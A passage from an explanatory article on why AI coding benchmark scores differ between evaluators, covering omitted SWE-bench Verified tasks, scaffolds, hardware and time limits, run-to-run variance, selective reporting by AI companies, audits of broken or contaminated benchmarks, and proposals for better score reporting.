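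That is only one model, and another could do worse on the same 16 tasks. Epoch AI puts the worst case at 3.2 points, for a model that solves all 484 other tasks and none of the 16. It expects the real effect to be far smaller, because runs on the leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16. Even if the other five are impossible, a model that solved everything else would lose only one point.

| Evaluator | Tasks used | Tasks omitted | Share omitted |
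|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, until September 2025 | 477 | 23 | 4.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | 483 | 17 | 3.4% |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 3.2% |
| Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2% |
| Anthropic, since May 2025 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Vals AI | 500 | 0 | 0% |

The last column is also the largest number of points by which each omission could inflate a score.

Epoch AI does not accuse OpenAI of misconduct, and it names GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet together as examples of the same practice.

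### Scaffolds, hardware and chance

In its newsletter, Epoch AI ranks the scaffold well above the test environment as a source of score differences. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold shifted the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15 points, compared with 11 for GPT-5. Restoring the omitted tasks could have lowered GPT-5's score by at most 3.4 points.

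Some scaffold effects are larger still. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested Devstral 2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, on all 500 tasks with two scaffolds. The model averaged 63.5% with a minimal scaffold they wrote themselves and 34.9% with R2E-Gym.

The choice of scaffold can also change which company's model scores higher. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, ran several models with one simple scaffold, Terminus-2, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports the results as 50.5% for GPT-5.4 and 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The companies had reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's model is 4.3 points ahead on the companies' own figures but 6.2 points behind when both use the same scaffold. CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 with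 Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, which raised its score to 54.7%, so part of the difference comes from using a scaffold that suits OpenAI's models.

A model does not always score higher with its company's own tool. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI measured 82.6% for GPT-5.5 with the very simple mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex. The Codex runs took under two minutes per task on average, compared with about seven for the other runs, so the model may just have stopped sooner.

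The test environment also limits how much memory and processing power the model's programs can use. Anthropic measured the effect of these limits in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). It ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, under six hardware settings. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the recommended resources and shut it down if it used more. The model scored 6 points higher under the loosest setting, which had no limit.

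As Anthropic raised the resource limits to three times the recommended level, fewer containers crashed, but the score hardly changed because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Above that level, the model began to solve tasks in ways the tighter limits had prevented, such as installing large packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of its tasks ten times each, and giving the model five times the memory raised its score by 1.54 points, which is still almost four times GPT-5's lead over Opus 4.1 at launch.

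Time limits also affect scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench with Codex than with Terminus-2. Most of the gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long per task, because Terminus-2 was slower and had mainly been running out of time.

The same paper has the closest parallel to the 23 tasks OpenAI left out, because it measures how repairing a benchmark changes scores. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 12 of which had broken after release as packages or websites changed. They fixed the faults and compared 19 combinations of model and scaffold on the old and new versions. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points and rankings by up to three places, though the overall order stayed much the same. Most of the change came from five tasks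 whose tests had been rejecting valid solutions. The two weakest combinations scored slightly lower after the repairs. However, the faulty tasks made up nearly a third of that benchmark, while OpenAI left out less than a twentieth of SWE-bench Verified.

Scores vary even when the evaluator changes nothing. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified ten times each under four combinations of scaffold and sampling settings, making 60,000 task attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model give the same answer every time, did not remove the variation. The researchers traced it to small differences early in a run, often within the first few per cent of the text, that led the model to a different solution.

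### Selective reporting

SemiAnalysis, which had objected to the 477-task scores in August 2025, accused OpenAI of "sneaky benchmark reporting" in April 2026, this time over its new GPT-5.5 model (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026, *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*). In February, OpenAI had urged other developers to report SWE-bench Pro. But the main table in its GPT-5.5 announcement had an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE instead, and the comparison with rivals on SWE-bench Pro came near the bottom of the page. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%.

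OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), largely supports the critics. It mentions the 58.6% score halfway down, but compares it only with "previous models". The main table has figures for Opus 4.7 in seven rows, and GPT-5.5 is ahead in all of them. In the full tables at the end, Opus 4.7 is ahead in eight rows, none of which OpenAI included in the main table. *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5*, from the German technology site heise online, is more favorable. It welcomes the full tables, but points out that Expert-SWE and several other benchmarks have no scores for competing models.

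Kan and colleagues admitted to a similar fault in their own tests of GPT-5.5. They ran only some of the tasks in most benchmarks "to save money", and some of the subsets were not representative. For MCP Atlas, which tests how well models use outside services, they included only 21 of the 36 services. Their omissions probably distorted the results more than OpenAI's omission of 23 tasks did, but they disclosed them in the same passage as the results and did not claim a record.

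In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one it released to the public, and the released version later ranked far lower. OpenAI's 74.9% left out 23 tasks, but it was a score for the model OpenAI was launching.

In February, xAI published a chart of results on a mathematics competition that put its Grok 3 models ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The chart included Grok's score when it took the most common of 64 answers but left out the same measure for o3-mini-high, which scored higher when each model had only one attempt. OpenAI, by contrast, left out tasks from its own test and gave the number in a note.

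### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after its audit of 138 hard tasks found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that were too strict, like the pylint tests that import `get_annotation`. Others had tests that were too broad. In one sympy task, the original programmer had fixed three separate faults at once, and the tests check all three. The issue describes only one of them, so models often fixed that fault and still failed.

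The 82 flawed tasks, more than three times the 23 that OpenAI had left out, were lowering every company's scores. OpenAI described these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. But Vals AI later measured a score of 97% for Claude Opus 5, which means the model failed only 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Either many of the flaws were less serious than OpenAI thought or the model had information about what the tests required.

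Contamination, OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark, would explain the latter. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

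OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination by giving GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to elicit them from the model being tested. All three models reproduced parts of the human-written fixes. Gemini reproduced the issue and the fix when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples rather than a count of affected tasks, so its results do not show which company's scores benefited most from contamination.

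OpenAI also argued that progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from GPT-5's 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Starting from Opus 4.1's full-set score of 74.5% would make the rise 6.4 points instead of 6.0, which hardly affects the argument.

These faults affect safety assessments as well as marketing, because OpenAI uses coding tests in its Preparedness Framework. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model seem less capable than it is, and contamination makes it seem more capable. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI warned that flawed tests can end up "misrepresenting safety cases", a developer's arguments that a model is safe to release.

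That audit, from July 2026, covered SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Others had already warned against the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after the recommendation, audited 100 randomly chosen tasks, using Claude for the analysis, and found that many tests barely checked the required feature. In one task, the original programmers' "is not one of" check wrongly behaved like "is one of". The tests expected the faulty result, so a model that followed the instructions correctly would fail.

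OpenAI reached a similar view five months later. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of them. Human engineers, five to a task, identified 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The result weakens one part of SemiAnalysis's complaint about GPT-5.5, because a 5.7-point deficit on a benchmark with that many broken tasks is little evidence of which model writes better code. But OpenAI was still recommending SWE-bench Pro when it placed the unfavourable comparison near the bottom of the page, so the criticism of the presentation is still valid.

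### Proposals for reporting scores

Buchanan and colleagues want developers to treat benchmarks like software, with numbered releases, a digital fingerprint for each task and a public record of every change. The 477 tasks and the full 500 would then count as different versions, and the mismatch would be obvious if a company put scores on both in one ranking. They also prefer repairing tasks to removing them. Their minimum standard is that the reference solution runs reliably with at least 1.5 times the resources it needs. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to bring the 23 excluded tasks up to that standard or persuade the benchmark's maintainers to retire them for everyone.

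Anthropic focuses on hardware. It wants benchmark designers to specify, for each task, both the resources a container is guaranteed and the higher level at which the system shuts it down. It also wants evaluators to document what they used. It has no separate rule for omitted tasks, though a task that cannot run is an extreme case of the problem it describes. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of any lead under 3 points until both sides have documented and matched their setups. That advice would apply both to GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and to Opus 4.1's 1.7-point lead once OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on the full set.

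Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each test several times and calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect a difference of the expected size. That number is impractical for a gap of 0.4 points. Devstral 2's results with the minimal scaffold had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. If GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 varied as much, each company would need about 60 complete runs before the gap reached two standard errors, and OpenAI averaged four runs. More runs would not correct for omitted tasks, because every run would omit the same ones.

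Epoch AI's page is a practical model for disclosure. It gives the number of omitted tasks, the typical causes, the estimated effect on a real score, the worst case, and a dated list of changes with version numbers. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026 and scores rose sharply, it started a new version and retested the main models instead of mixing old and new results in its default chart. OpenAI's GPT-5 posts did not estimate the effect of omitting tasks, but the developer post lists the task names, so others can estimate it.

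The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have adopted some of these ideas. They set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0 with Anthropic's method, which is to run the tasks with plenty of spare capacity and then choose limits that do not affect the scores. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, they also revised 20 tasks and removed eight, which cut the total from 74 to 66. The eight removed tasks are a larger share of the benchmark than the 23 that OpenAI left out of SWE-bench Verified, but they were removed for every model on the new leaderboard.
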